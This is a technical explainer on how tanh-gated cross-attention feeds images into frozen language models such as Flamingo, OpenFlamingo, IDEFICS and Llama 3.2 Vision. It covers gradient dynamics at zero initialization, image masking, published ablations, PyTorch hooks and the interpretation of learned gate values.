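# Interpreting tanh-gated cross-attention layers that feed images into frozen language models

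## How a gated cross-attention block works

Tanh-gated cross-attention gives a text-only language model access to images. Engineers freeze the weights of a trained language model and insert new layers between the existing ones. The new layers add information computed from an image to the language model's intermediate vectors. A gate scales each addition. The gate is a single learned number that starts at zero, so at the start of training the enlarged model gives exactly the same output as the original.

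*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes three models built this way at DeepMind, with roughly 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters. OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two model families with public weights, later copied the design. It is still in use in the OpenMOSS team's model for live video, described in the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026). The design appeals to interpretability researchers because image information can reach the language model only through the inserted layers. If a trained Flamingo gets something right about a picture, either the information came through those layers or the model inferred it from the text.

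### The parts around the block

All of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the current vectors and adds it to that token's vector. The running sum at each text position is the *residual stream*. After the top layer, the stream at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. An *update* is the vector that one sublayer adds.

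A transformer layer contains a self-attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. In self-attention, each position produces a query vector, and that position and every earlier one supply a key and a value. The match between the query and each key sets a weight for that key's position, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Cross-attention performs the same operation with queries from the text, but takes its keys and values from another source, here the image.

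The language model is called *frozen* because its pretrained weights don't change during multimodal training. Flamingo uses the 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameter versions of Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. In the largest Flamingo, almost 90% of all weights are frozen.

A vision encoder, pretrained separately and also frozen, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The grid grows with the image's resolution, and with the number of frames if the input is a video, so cross-attending to it directly would take a lot of compute. Alayrac and colleagues therefore put a small trainable transformer, the *Perceiver Resampler*, between the encoder and the cross-attention layers. It has six layers, about 194 million parameters, and 64 learned query vectors. The queries cross-attend to the flattened grid, and also to each other because their own keys and values are concatenated with the grid's.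 The resampler outputs 64 *visual tokens* regardless of the image's size.

Each of the 64 visual tokens from Flamingo's resampler can mix features from anywhere in the image, so a large attention weight on one of them does not identify a location in the image. MOSS-VL has no such resampler. It merges each two-by-two group of patches into one visual token and attaches a position code, so its tokens still correspond to particular places in the frame.

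### Inside the block

A *gated block* sits just before a frozen layer. Flamingo-3B has one before every layer, and the larger Flamingo models have them at wider intervals. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, gives the order of operations as gated cross-attention, then a gated feed-forward sublayer (the "dense" one), then the frozen layer with its own self-attention and feed-forward. Here, x is the residual stream entering the block, and v is the visual tokens.

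The cross-attention comes first. For one attention head, at text position i,

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K vⱼ, βᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where j runs over the visual tokens and d is the length of a query (128 in Flamingo). The head's output is Σⱼ βᵢⱼ W_V vⱼ, and one more matrix, W_O, combines the heads and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. All of these matrices are new, and training starts them from random values. Notice the division of labour: the text decides the weights, and the picture supplies everything that the head averages.

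The block then scales this output and adds it to the stream:

y = x + tanh(α_attn) · Attn(x, v)

The dense sublayer works on the result and has a gate of its own:

z = y + tanh(α_dense) · FF(y)

The frozen layer then processes z as it would the output of the layer below. Attn and FF stand for the whole sublayers, including any normalization of their inputs. The two α's are learned scalars, and every block has its own pair. The *gate value* is tanh(α), which lies between −1 and 1. A block's two gate values are called the *attention gate* and the *dense gate*.

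Several things about these two lines are easy to miss, and they matter for anyone who later wants to read a trained model.

After training, a gate value is constant across all images, words and vector components, so it cannot admit more of the attention output for the word "dog" than for the word "the". If a block treats those words differently, the difference comes from Attn(x, v), where the queries depend on the text. Attention has no built-in way to output nothing, because the weights βᵢⱼ sum to one. Even at a word for which the image is irrelevant, the block still computes a weighted average over the image features and adds it. That average may be a short vector, or may point in a direction that the later layers ignore, but the gate causes neither.

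The tanh caps the multiplier at 1 but doesn't limit the size of the update, because the matrices W_V and W_O can still grow during training.

The dense sublayer never receives the visual tokens. Its input is y, the original text stream x plus what cross-attention added, and it would perform some of the same computation without an image. A block can therefore have a large effect on the stream even if only part of that effect is related to the image.

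### The image never joins the text

Many vision-language models use a simpler method. LLaVA, an open-source visual assistant that Vo also describes, projects image features into the same space as word vectors and places them before the prompt as extra tokens. The language model's ordinary self-attention then processes them as it does word vectors.

In a gated design the text sequence contains only a tag that marks where the image stood. MOSS-VL does much the same for video: each frame leaves one placeholder token and a few timestamp tokens in the text, and the visual tokens stay outside, where cross-attention uses them as keys and values. (One passage in Vo's book lists Flamingo with the models that insert visual tokens as a prefix. The book's later and longer account of Flamingo has it right.)

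In a Flamingo-style model, gated cross-attention adds all visual information to the residual-stream vectors of text tokens, such as a word of the question, a comma or the image tag. The frozen self-attention layers can then carry that information to later positions. Because the image has no position of its own in the residual stream, researchers have to look for its representation at the text positions.

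### What the zero start does

When α is 0 in every gate, y = x and z = y, so each block outputs its input unchanged and every frozen layer receives the same input as in the original text model. The equality is exact because zero times any finite vector is zero, whatever random values the new matrices contain.

This raises a fair question. If the gate multiplies everything by zero, how does the block ever begin to learn?

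Write L for the training loss, uᵢ for the raw output of the sublayer at text position i, gᵢ for the gradient of L with respect to yᵢ, and θ for the sublayer's weights. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂α = (1 − tanh²α) · Σᵢ gᵢ · uᵢ

∂L/∂θ = tanh(α) · Σᵢ (∂uᵢ/∂θ)ᵀ gᵢ

with the sums running over all text positions in the training batch. Now set α to 0. The factor in front of the first sum becomes 1, and the gradient on α is simply the inner product of the loss gradient with the sublayer's output, added up over positions. The random weights produce some output, so this is almost never zero. The factor in front of the second sum is zero, and so is the gradient on every weight in the sublayer. The gate moves first.

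α moves in whichever direction makes the still-random output lower the loss. It rises if the inner product of the loss gradient and that output is negative and falls if it is positive, so the sign a gate first takes depends on the random initialization.

The same argument applies to the dense gate, with FF(y) as the output. It also applies to the Perceiver Resampler, which receives gradients only through the cross-attention layers. Each layer's tanh(α_attn) scales those gradients, so the Resampler cannot learn until at least one attention gate moves away from zero.

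The random initial weights are necessary. If W_O were initialized to zero along with α, then u would be zero, and so would the gradient on α. The gradient on W_O would also be zero because the gate is closed, so the attention path would stay shut throughout training.

For example, take one text position with a two-component stream x = (1, 0) and a visual token simplified to the number 2. The sublayer multiplies the token by the weights w = (0.5, −0.25), so its raw output is u = (1, −0.5). Let the loss be half the squared distance from y to the target (2, 1), and take plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.2.

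| | α | Gate value | w | y | Loss | Gradient on α | Gradient on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.500, −0.250) | (1, 0) | 1.000 | −0.500 | (0, 0) |
| Before step 2 | 0.100 | 0.0997 | (0.500, −0.250) | (1.100, −0.050) | 0.956 | −0.372 | (−0.179, −0.209) |
| After step 2 | 0.174 | 0.173 | (0.536, −0.208) | (1.185, −0.072) | 0.907 | | |

At the start, the loss gradient is y minus the target, which is (−1, −1). Its inner product with u is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so step 1 raises α from 0 to 0.1 and does not change w. In step 2, the gate value is about 0.1, so a tenth of the usual gradient reaches w and both weights begin to change.

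The second component of y needs to rise to match the target, but its random weight of −0.25 pushes it down, and step 1 cannot correct this. The gate opens anyway because the first component gains more than the second loses, so the second component goes from 0 to −0.05. In step 2 the weight begins to move towards the right sign, but the second component still gets slightly worse because the gate opens faster than the weight improves.

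This happens more slowly in Flamingo's training. Alayrac and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, and raised the learning rate linearly from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 5,000 steps. With AdamW, a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large its gradient. A gate that moved at full speed in one direction throughout this warm-up would reach an α of about 0.25. AdamW's weight decay also shrinks the sublayer's weights slightly even while their gradient is zero, so they don't stay exactly fixed, but the loss has no influence on them until the gate has moved.

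The idea is older than Flamingo. Alayrac and colleagues cite *ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020), which replaces the usual residual step with x + αF(x), where α starts at 0, and notes that the gradients for the parameters of F vanish at first. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues wanted to train very deep networks from scratch. They gated every layer, used α directly without a tanh, and shared one α between the self-attention and feed-forward sublayers of a layer, whereas Flamingo has a gate for each. The tanh makes no difference at the very beginning of training because its slope at zero is 1.

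Bachlechner and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from the learned scalar itself or from starting it at zero. A 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed 8,800 iterations to reach a fixed level of compression when α started at 0. It needed 14,506 when α started at 1, slightly more than the 13,690 needed by an ordinary transformer with learning-rate warm-up. With 64 layers, training diverged when α started at 1 but went normally when it started at 0. This is decent evidence that starting at zero is what helps, at least in networks where every layer is learning. The case for starting at zero should be even stronger in Flamingo, because frozen layers cannot adapt to random vectors newly added to their input.

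### Which image a word can attend to

A Flamingo prompt may contain many images with text between them. In the standard test format, it contains a few worked examples, each an image with its caption or answer, followed by the test image. A mask limits which visual tokens each text position can use. Alayrac and colleagues define a function φ that maps each text position to the index of the last image before it, or 0 if there is none. Cross-attention at each position uses only the tokens of image φ.

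Suppose the prompt is a photo of a dog, the caption "a dog on a beach", a photo of a cat, and the caption "a cat on a sofa". Every word of the cat caption has φ = 2, so the mask lets those words attend to the 64 visual tokens of the cat photo but not to those of the dog photo. If they contain any information about the dog photo, cross-attention added it at the words "a dog on a beach", and the language model's self-attention then carried it forward.

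For text before the first image, φ is 0 and there is nothing to attend to, so programmers have to handle this case explicitly. If the mask gives every forbidden token the same large negative score and all the tokens are forbidden, the softmax is uniform instead of zero, and the text receives an average of images that should be masked. The dense sublayer runs at those positions either way.

When Alayrac and colleagues let each position attend to all previous images instead of hiding the earlier ones, their overall score fell from 70.7 to 63.5. They tentatively attribute the drop to cross-attention having no explicit way to tell one image from another in that setup. They also tried numbering the image tags and adding a learned index to the visual features, but found these less robust when the number of images at test time differed from the number in training. This robustness mattered because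 they trained with at most five images per sequence and tested with up to 32.

On a web page, the text about a picture can come before or after it, and the training data didn't label which. So during training, a coin toss for each page decided whether the text attended to the previous image or the next one. Always using the previous image scored 69.6, always using the next scored 70.4, and the coin toss scored 70.7, so the choice made little difference to the score. But on about half of the web pages used in training, the text attended to an image that came after it, which may well have left traces in the trained model.

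The mask matters for interpretation mainly because the layout of the prompt, not anything the model has learned, determines which image a word can draw on directly. A block can compare two images at a word's position only if information about at least one of them reached that position through the text.

### The 2022 ablations

Most of the evidence that the gates help comes from one set of experiments on Flamingo-3B. Alayrac and colleagues retrained the model many times, changing one feature each time and using smaller batches and a shorter schedule than for the final models. They tested each version with four worked examples in the prompt (4 "shots") on validation data from the five benchmarks they had set aside for design decisions. COCO and VATEX test captioning of images and videos, and OKVQA, VQAv2 and MSVDQA test question answering about them. The overall score is the average of the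 five results, each divided by the best published result at the time.

| Version of Flamingo-3B | COCO | VATEX | OKVQA | VQAv2 | MSVDQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.5 | 53.4 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 70.7 |
| No tanh gates | 78.4 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 52.9 | 35.9 | 66.5 |
| Plain cross-attention blocks | 80.6 | 50.7 | 41.5 | 53.4 | 32.9 | 66.9 |
| New layers stacked on top of the language model | 79.2 | 47.8 | 36.1 | 50.8 | 32.2 | 63.1 |
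| Pretrained language model also trained | 81.2 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 62.7 |

Removing the gates lowered the overall score by 4.2 points, and Alayrac and colleagues add that it made training unstable, though they give no figures. The largest drops were in captioning, with 8.1 points lost on COCO and 5.9 on VATEX, while the three question-answering benchmarks lost between 0.4 and 2.9. This shows that a model trained with gates from the start ends up better than one trained without them, but not what a gate of, say, 0.4 does in the finished network. It also doesn't separate the effect of starting the gate at zero from the effect of having a scalar at all. The ReZero comparison is the closest available evidence on that question.

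Using plain cross-attention, the kind in the original Transformer decoder, also shrinks the model from 3.2 billion parameters to 2.4 billion. The 0.8 billion difference matches the size of 24 dense sublayers of Flamingo-3B's width. The 3.8-point loss is therefore probably due largely to the missing dense sublayers, and some of it may simply reflect the model's smaller size. Stacking the new layers on top of the language model, instead of between its layers, did worse than either of the other changes.

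Each row comes from a single training run. Alayrac and colleagues report no error bars because they had not seen enough variance between runs to justify repeating them. A gap of four points is likely real, but the gap of 0.4 between the ungated version and plain cross-attention is not worth interpreting.

Training the pretrained language model instead of freezing it lowered the overall score by 8 points. Alayrac and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. The individual benchmarks fit that explanation quite well. Video captioning improved slightly, while OKVQA and VQAv2, which depend more on the language model's stored knowledge, dropped by 8.4 points each. In a further run, they mixed the language model's original text data back into the training and used a lower learning rate for its weights. The overall score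 recovered to 68.6, still below the frozen version, and training took much more compute.

Practice still varies despite this last finding. In MOSS-VL, which has 12 gated layers among the 36 layers of a Qwen3-8B language model, the OpenMOSS team froze the language model only for the first stage of training, about 150 billion tokens. They then trained all the weights together on roughly 1,250 billion more, including text-only material from the second stage onward. The gates still start at zero, which protects the language model while the new layers are at their most random. Setting every gate to zero after training recovers the original language model, Chinchilla, in Flamingo, but not in MOSS-VL. MOSS-VL's language model has spent most of its multimodal training adjusting to the gated layers, and it may work worse without them than the original Qwen3-8B.

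## Choosing a model and reaching its gates

DeepMind never released Flamingo's weights, so outside researchers have to work on other models. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes an open replication in five versions with 3 to 9 billion parameters. IDEFICS, an open-access reproduction of Flamingo according to Hugging Face's *idefics-80b* model card, comes in 9B and 80B sizes. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, released in September 2024 with 11B and 90B parameters, inserts the same kind of tanh-gated block into Llama 3.1, though it isn't a replication of Flamingo.

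| Model | Language model | Vision encoder | Resampler | Insertion interval | Gated blocks | Language-model parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | MPT-1B, 24 layers | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes | 1 | 24 | Two marker embeddings |
| OpenFlamingo-4B | RedPajama-3B, 32 layers | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes | 2 | 16 | None |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | MPT-7B, 32 layers | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes | 4 | 8 | Two marker embeddings |
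| IDEFICS-9B | LLaMA-7B, 32 layers | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Yes | 4 | 8 | Embeddings of added tokens; everything in the instruct version |
| IDEFICS-80B | LLaMA-65B, 80 layers | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Yes | 4 | 20 | As for IDEFICS-9B |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Meta's own | No | 4 | 8 | None, by Meta's account |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | Llama 3.1 70B, 80 layers | Meta's own | No | 4 | 20 | None, by Meta's account |

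The interval is measured in layers of the original language model. The correct IDEFICS values are in the configuration file that comes with the weights, not in the library's defaults. Hugging Face's *IDEFICS* documentation describes the default configuration as similar to IDEFICS-9B, but those defaults have an interval of 1 and no resampler. A model built from them would have 32 gated blocks instead of 8.

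Starting with OpenFlamingo-3B takes the least compute, and it is the only model with a block before every layer. Its weakness is performance. Gao and colleagues found that OpenFlamingo models reach 80 to 89% of the corresponding Flamingo's scores on average, but the gap varies by task. Without worked examples, OpenFlamingo-9B matches Flamingo-9B on COCO captions (79.5 against 79.4) and slightly beats it on VQAv2 (52.7 against 51.8). On OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, it trails by 6.9 points. On HatefulMemes, a test of spotting hateful image-text combinations, it scores between 51.6 and 54.0 in the settings with 0, 4 and 32 examples, where guessing gives 50. Because these scores are so close to chance, there is little point in using HatefulMemes to study which block does what.

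### Differences that change the conclusions

Models with the same interval between blocks can have them in different places. With the original language model's layers numbered from 0, the IDEFICS code puts a block before layers 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 28 in the 9B model. OpenFlamingo-9B has them before layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. For Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, GitCode's *Hugging Face Transformers 中的 Mllama* lists the cross-attention layers as entries 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38 of a 40-entry list. That list also counts the inserted layers. In the original model's numbering, they again come before layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31.

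The first IDEFICS block operates on bare word embeddings, and its cross-attention uses no position code, so every occurrence of "dog" produces the same query there, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The same is true of the first block in OpenFlamingo-3B. In OpenFlamingo-9B and Llama, three ordinary self-attention layers come before the first block. Four frozen layers follow the last block in IDEFICS-9B, and only one follows it in OpenFlamingo-9B.

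Nearly all the weights in an OpenFlamingo block are in the dense sublayer, which never receives a visual token. The cross-attention has 8 heads of width 64, so its update can only vary within a 512-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in the 9B model. Each block therefore has about 5 million attention weights, compared with 134 million in the dense sublayer. In IDEFICS-9B, the heads together span the full width of the residual stream, and each block has about 44 million attention weights and 135 million dense weights.

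**Marker embeddings.** OpenFlamingo adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one marking an image's position and one marking the end of the text associated with it. Their embeddings were trained in the 3B and 9B models but stayed at their random initial values in the 4B models, because of a complication with splitting the model across GPUs. A trained marker can act as a general cue for captioning that reaches the frozen layers without passing through any gate. It can't carry an image's content, because its embedding is the same for every image.

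Gao and colleagues measured the effect of freezing the two marker embeddings in a small model built on OPT-125M, trained on a third of the usual number of interleaved samples. With no worked examples, freezing them lowered the COCO score from 46.5 to 41.9 and VQAv2 accuracy from 17.6 to 5.5. With eight examples, VQAv2 accuracy still fell from 28.7 to 18.8. The large VQAv2 losses may be partly due to format, because generation stops at the end marker or after five tokens, and an answer that runs on fails the exact-match scoring. OpenFlamingo-4B also gets worse with many examples (its VQAv2 score drops from 49.0 with four to 43.0 with 32), but it also has a different language model, so the frozen embeddings may not be the only cause. Another OpenFlamingo size would be a better choice for work on few-shot prompts.

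**Scalar or per-channel gates.** The released IDEFICS models have one number per gate. The code's `alpha_type="vector"` option instead gives each component of the residual stream its own gate, as does at least one later adaptation of OpenFlamingo's code. Such a vector can average near zero even when every channel is wide open, if half the gates are positive and half are negative. Printing the parameter's shape before quoting a gate value shows which kind of gate the model has. Hugging Face's *PyTorch Idefics model* also allows gates to start at one or at random values, so a model trained with this code didn't necessarily start from closed gates.

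**Normalized queries and keys.** IDEFICS and Llama 3.2 Vision rescale every query and key to a standard length, apart from a learned factor per component, before taking their inner product. With those factors at one and heads of width d, the score q · k / √d can't exceed √d, or about 11.3 for the 128-wide heads of IDEFICS-9B. Attention can still be very sharp, but a visual token can't receive more of it merely because its key is long, as it can in OpenFlamingo, which lacks this step. None of these models normalizes the values, so the step doesn't limit the size of the update.

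"Instruct" means different things in different model names. Gao and colleagues use it for versions whose language model had already been instruction-tuned on text. They then froze that language model as usual and did no visual instruction tuning. Hugging Face made the IDEFICS instruct models by fine-tuning the finished base models with all parameters unfrozen, including the language model and the vision encoder. Meta reports that it left the language model's weights unchanged when it trained the image adapter. For the Llama instruct versions, comparing the text layers directly with Llama 3.1 Instruct is safer than relying on that report and takes a few minutes.

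In OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, the attention update is exactly zero at positions before the first image, but the dense sublayer still runs there and changes the residual stream. vLLM, a program for serving language models, sets both updates to zero at those positions in its version of Llama 3.2 Vision. When a Llama prompt has no image, the model skips the gated layers entirely. AlexHung29629's *modeling_llama3.py* keeps this behavior from the Hugging Face code it adapts.

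This changes the meaning of a text-only score. Without an image, a Llama 3.2 Vision model is just its language model, while an IDEFICS model given a prompt with no image positions is its language model plus the dense sublayers. The IDEFICS model still needs a dummy picture to run, because the code raises an error without image input. The difference also affects standard benchmarks. For their zero-shot tests, Gao and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt with the images removed, so a good part of each prompt is text that attends to no image.

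Implementations of the same weights may differ on this point. One way to check an implementation is to run the same text with two different images. The residual stream at positions before the first image marker should be the same in both runs.

### Parameter names and hooks

The learned parameter in each codebase is α, so the gate value is tanh(α). In torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, each gate is a small module instead of a bare parameter, and the module outputs the gated update.

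| Code base | Attention gate | Dense gate | Raw attention output | Raw dense output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | `attn_gate` | `ff_gate` | `attn` | `ff` |
| IDEFICS (Hugging Face) | `alpha_cross_attn` | `alpha_dense` | `cross_attn` | `mlp` |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (Hugging Face, vLLM) | `cross_attn_attn_gate` | `cross_attn_mlp_gate` | `cross_attn` | `mlp` |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (torchtune) | `ca_scale` | `mlp_scale` | `attn` | `mlp` |

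OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS both keep their blocks in a list called `gated_cross_attn_layers`. The IDEFICS list contains only the blocks, numbered from 0. The OpenFlamingo list has an entry for every language-model layer, with `None` where there is no block, so the first block of the 9B model is entry 3. OpenFlamingo also registers each block a second time inside the layer it precedes, and a saved checkpoint may list the same gate under either name or both. In Llama, the gated layers are in the main layer list among the ordinary ones.

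Averaging every parameter with "gate" in its name gives a misleading result, because the word also appears in the names of unrelated components. `gate_proj` is an ordinary weight matrix in the feed-forward sublayers of IDEFICS and Llama. Llama's vision encoder has its own tanh gates, `gate_attn` and `gate_ffn`, which are unrelated to the language model. In the IDEFICS code, `cross_attention_gate` is a fixed mask of ones and zeros that marks which text positions can attend to an image.

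A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time a module has run, with the module's inputs and output. This is enough to record both sublayers of every block in IDEFICS:

```python
saved = {}

def keep(name):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        out = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
        saved.setdefault(name, []).append(out.detach().float().cpu())
    return hook

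for i, block in enumerate(model.model.gated_cross_attn_layers):
    block.cross_attn.register_forward_hook(keep(f"attn{i}"))
    block.mlp.register_forward_hook(keep(f"dense{i}"))
```

The hook records the attention output before the gate is applied, so the update is the recorded output multiplied by tanh(α). In IDEFICS, the hook also records the output before the no-image mask is applied, so the values at text positions that have no image to attend to need to be set to zero before computing any statistics. OpenFlamingo applies its mask inside the attention module, so its recorded output is already zero at those positions.

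You could instead hook the whole block and subtract its input from its output. That gives the sum of the two updates, but in bfloat16, the 16-bit format many people use for these models, a change smaller than about 0.2% of a component is lost to rounding. Hooking the sublayers avoids that loss.

Hugging Face's built-in outputs cannot replace hooks in IDEFICS. The option that returns attention weights covers only the language model's self-attention. The option that returns hidden states records the residual stream at the language model's own layers, so the difference between two neighbouring states can mix a cross-attention block's contribution with that of the layer after it.

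During generation, the hooks run once for the whole prompt and then once per new token, with one text position per call. Llama computes the visual keys and values in the first step and stores them inside each cross-attention layer. From the second step on, the generation code no longer passes in the image, and hooks on the key and value projections don't fire. New pixels would have no effect at that point, so swapping the image halfway through a caption means replacing the stored keys and values. IDEFICS recomputes the keys and values from the visual tokens at every step. OpenFlamingo does too, using visual tokens that it keeps attached to each layer, and it treats all generated text as following the last image in the prompt.

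For most measurements, it is easier to avoid the problem by generating the caption first, then running the prompt and caption through the model together in a single pass with caching off. One recording then contains every position.

Plain hooks are enough for reading activations, changing gates and replacing one sublayer's output. NNsight and pyvene, two libraries for recording and editing activations, wrap ordinary PyTorch modules, so they can address these blocks by the names in the table. They become useful when an experiment involves many coordinated replacements across layers and positions. TransformerLens, the usual choice for text models, is less suitable because its original `HookedTransformer` class rebuilds each model from its own components, which don't include a gated cross-attention block. vLLM is also awkward to use here because it is built for speed, and its Llama 3.2 Vision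 class is marked as working only with the older V0 engine.

### The first check: every gate at zero

The first step, before measuring anything, is to set all the gates to zero and compare the model with the text model it came from. *Gated Cross-Attention*, an unsigned programming guide, recommends this for a newly built model as the easiest way to catch a wiring bug before a long training run. On a trained model, the same test also shows whether the language model stayed frozen.

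```python
backup = {}
with torch.no_grad():
    for name, p in model.named_parameters():
        if name.endswith(("alpha_cross_attn", "alpha_dense")):
            backup[name] = p.clone()
            p.zero_()
```

The test gives both models the same plain text, without image markers, and compares their logits (the raw scores for each possible next token). IDEFICS appends the scores of its added tokens after the regular vocabulary, so the comparison should use only the first 32,000 columns of its output. For Llama, the test should also include an image, since text alone would skip the gated layers and pass trivially. The image needs a placeholder token that Llama 3.1 doesn't have, so both models should receive vectors from the vision model's embedding layer instead of token IDs. The placeholder has no logit because, according to Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation, the input embedding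 has one more token than the output head.

If both sides use 32-bit precision and the same attention implementation, the remaining differences should be about the size of rounding error. In bfloat16, two correct programs can differ visibly just because they add numbers in a different order.

If the logits don't match, comparing the language model's weights with the original's, tensor by tensor, shows whether the language model was trained further. This is expected for an IDEFICS instruct model, but it limits later claims. As with MOSS-VL, closing the gates no longer recovers the original text model, and some of the skill in using images may be in the language model's own layers.

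If the weights are identical, comparing the residual streams layer by layer shows where they first diverge. A difference before layer 0 usually comes from the embeddings. A difference at a gated block probably means that its dense gate is still open, which is easy to overlook because that gate's name doesn't mention attention. A difference inside a frozen layer suggests different position numbers or padding. If the output contains NaN, a sublayer has overflowed to infinity, and multiplying that by a closed gate's zero gives NaN.

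With the gates closed and markers in the prompt, OpenFlamingo-3B and 9B should still match the original text model if both receive the same embedding vectors. They won't reproduce the text model's output for the same prompt without markers, because the trained marker vectors are still part of their input. Passing this check also doesn't prove that the images are being processed correctly, since a closed gate blocks the image pipeline's output whether or not the pipeline works. Restoring the saved gate values and having the model caption a few familiar photographs tests the image pipeline.

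### Why Hugging Face left the design

Hugging Face dropped gated cross-attention in its next model, Idefics2, which places image features in the text sequence much as LLaVA does. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues explain the choice in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024). They compared the two designs under the same conditions, first with the pretrained vision encoder and language model frozen, then with both adapted through LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weight matrices.

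When all the pretrained parts were frozen, cross-attention did better than the design that puts image features in the text sequence. Adapting those parts raised cross-attention's average benchmark score by only 0.6 points but raised the other design's by 12.9, enough to overtake it. A likely reason is that the gated blocks already give a frozen model many trainable layers at many depths, so adaptation has less to improve. In the other design, a frozen language model has to process image features with layers trained only on text.

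The result doesn't make cross-attention a bad design, and MOSS-VL uses it with a language model that isn't frozen. But cross-attention had its advantage when the language model was frozen, and freezing also makes the zero-gate check exact. As developers moved to training the whole model, they had less reason to build the kind that is easiest to analyze. For an analyst who wants a strong model with an unchanged language model inside it, Llama 3.2 Vision is the best option in the table, but it has no resampler, so a large image produces thousands of visual tokens instead of 64.

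## Reading the gate values across depth

Gate values are the easiest thing to read in one of these models. IDEFICS-9B has only 16 of them, two for each of its eight cross-attention blocks. But a large gate doesn't necessarily mark a block where the image matters more, because the gate is only one factor in the size of an update. The other factors also differ from block to block, and training can produce the same update through many combinations of gate value and other factors.

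### The curve for Flamingo-3B

The main published observation comes from an appendix to the Flamingo paper, where Alayrac and colleagues plotted the absolute gate values of Flamingo-3B throughout training. This model has a gated cross-attention block before each of its 24 language model layers. The values grow quickly from zero in every layer and seem to be larger in deeper layers. Alayrac and colleagues take the growth as a sign that all layers of the frozen language model use the visual information. They are more cautious about the depth trend because the scale of the activations before the gate may also vary with depth.

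There is a limit to how quickly a gate can open. α can reach 0.25 during Flamingo's warm-up and gain roughly another 0.5 in the next 5,000 steps. The gate value, tanh(α), would then be 0.64 after 2% of a 500,000-step run, and the rise would look almost vertical on a plot of the whole run. Because AdamW largely cancels the size of a gradient, a steep rise shows that the gradient on α kept the same sign, not that it was large.

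The claim that all layers use the visual information also needs some caution, because an attention gate can open without the block passing on anything specific to the picture. Part of the average over the visual tokens is probably much the same for every image. Adding this nearly constant vector might help the frozen model by pushing it towards the style of captions, and training would then open the gate because doing so lowers the loss.

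An open gate doesn't mean that the block is necessary. When Alayrac and colleagues trained a version with a block before every fourth layer instead of every layer, the overall score fell only from 70.7 to 68.8. A version with a single block in the middle still scored 59.8.

### Values for the open models

A short search found no table of learned gate values for OpenFlamingo, IDEFICS or Llama 3.2 Vision, though one may exist in a repository issue or a paper's appendix. Hugging Face's documentation lists the options for initializing the IDEFICS gates but not their learned values. Graphcore Research's *Llama 3.2 Vision*, a detailed walkthrough of the 11B model, shows attention maps but no gate values.

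The weights are public, so anyone can fill this gap. The following loop reads the gates straight from the downloaded IDEFICS files, without a GPU and without loading the rest of the model:

```python
from glob import glob
from safetensors import safe_open

for path in sorted(glob("idefics-9b/*.safetensors")):
    with safe_open(path, framework="pt") as f:
        for name in f.keys():
            if name.endswith(("alpha_cross_attn", "alpha_dense")):
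                alpha = f.get_tensor(name).float()
                print(name, tuple(alpha.shape),
                      alpha.tanh().flatten()[:4].tolist())
```

For Llama in the Hugging Face format, the loop works with the gate names listed earlier.

### Why a larger gate can mean a smaller effect

Take two blocks of an imaginary model. The numbers are invented, and "raw output" means the sublayer's output before the gate scales it.

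| | Gate value | Length of raw output | Length of update | Length of residual stream | Relative update size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early block | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Late block | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 0.1 |

The late block's gate is four times as large as the early block's, but its update changes the residual stream only a fifth as much, relative to the stream's norm. Ranking the blocks by gate value would therefore put them in the wrong order for how much they change the stream.

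Suppose the late block's raw output also had length 50. Its update would have length 40 and its relative update size would be 0.5, the same as in the early block, even though its gate value is four times as large.

A similar effect may well explain the depth trend in Flamingo-3B. The norm of a transformer's residual stream usually grows with depth, because every layer adds to the stream. The sublayers in OpenFlamingo, IDEFICS and Llama normalize their text input first, so their raw output doesn't grow just because the stream has. A late block therefore needs a larger gate, or larger weights, to have the same relative effect as an early one. Alayrac and colleagues don't report norms for the raw outputs or the stream, so it is unknown whether this explains the Flamingo curve. For the open models, measuring both norms on real inputs would answer the question.

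### The same model with different gates

The problem goes deeper than missing measurements. Two models can have very different gates and still compute exactly the same function.

Write h for the combined output of the attention heads at one text position, before the output matrix W_O. For any number c larger than the gate value,

tanh(α) · W_O h = (tanh(α) / c) · (c W_O) h

With c = 2, a gate of 0.8 becomes 0.4 (α drops from 1.10 to 0.42) and every entry of W_O doubles, so the update stays the same for every image and word. In the dense sublayer, the gate can be rescaled in the same way against the last matrix and its bias, if it has one.

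Anyone could apply this rescaling to a released checkpoint, block by block, to set all the gates to 0.1 or make them shrink with depth instead of grow. Apart from rounding, the model's outputs would not change, so the gate values alone can't settle which blocks matter.

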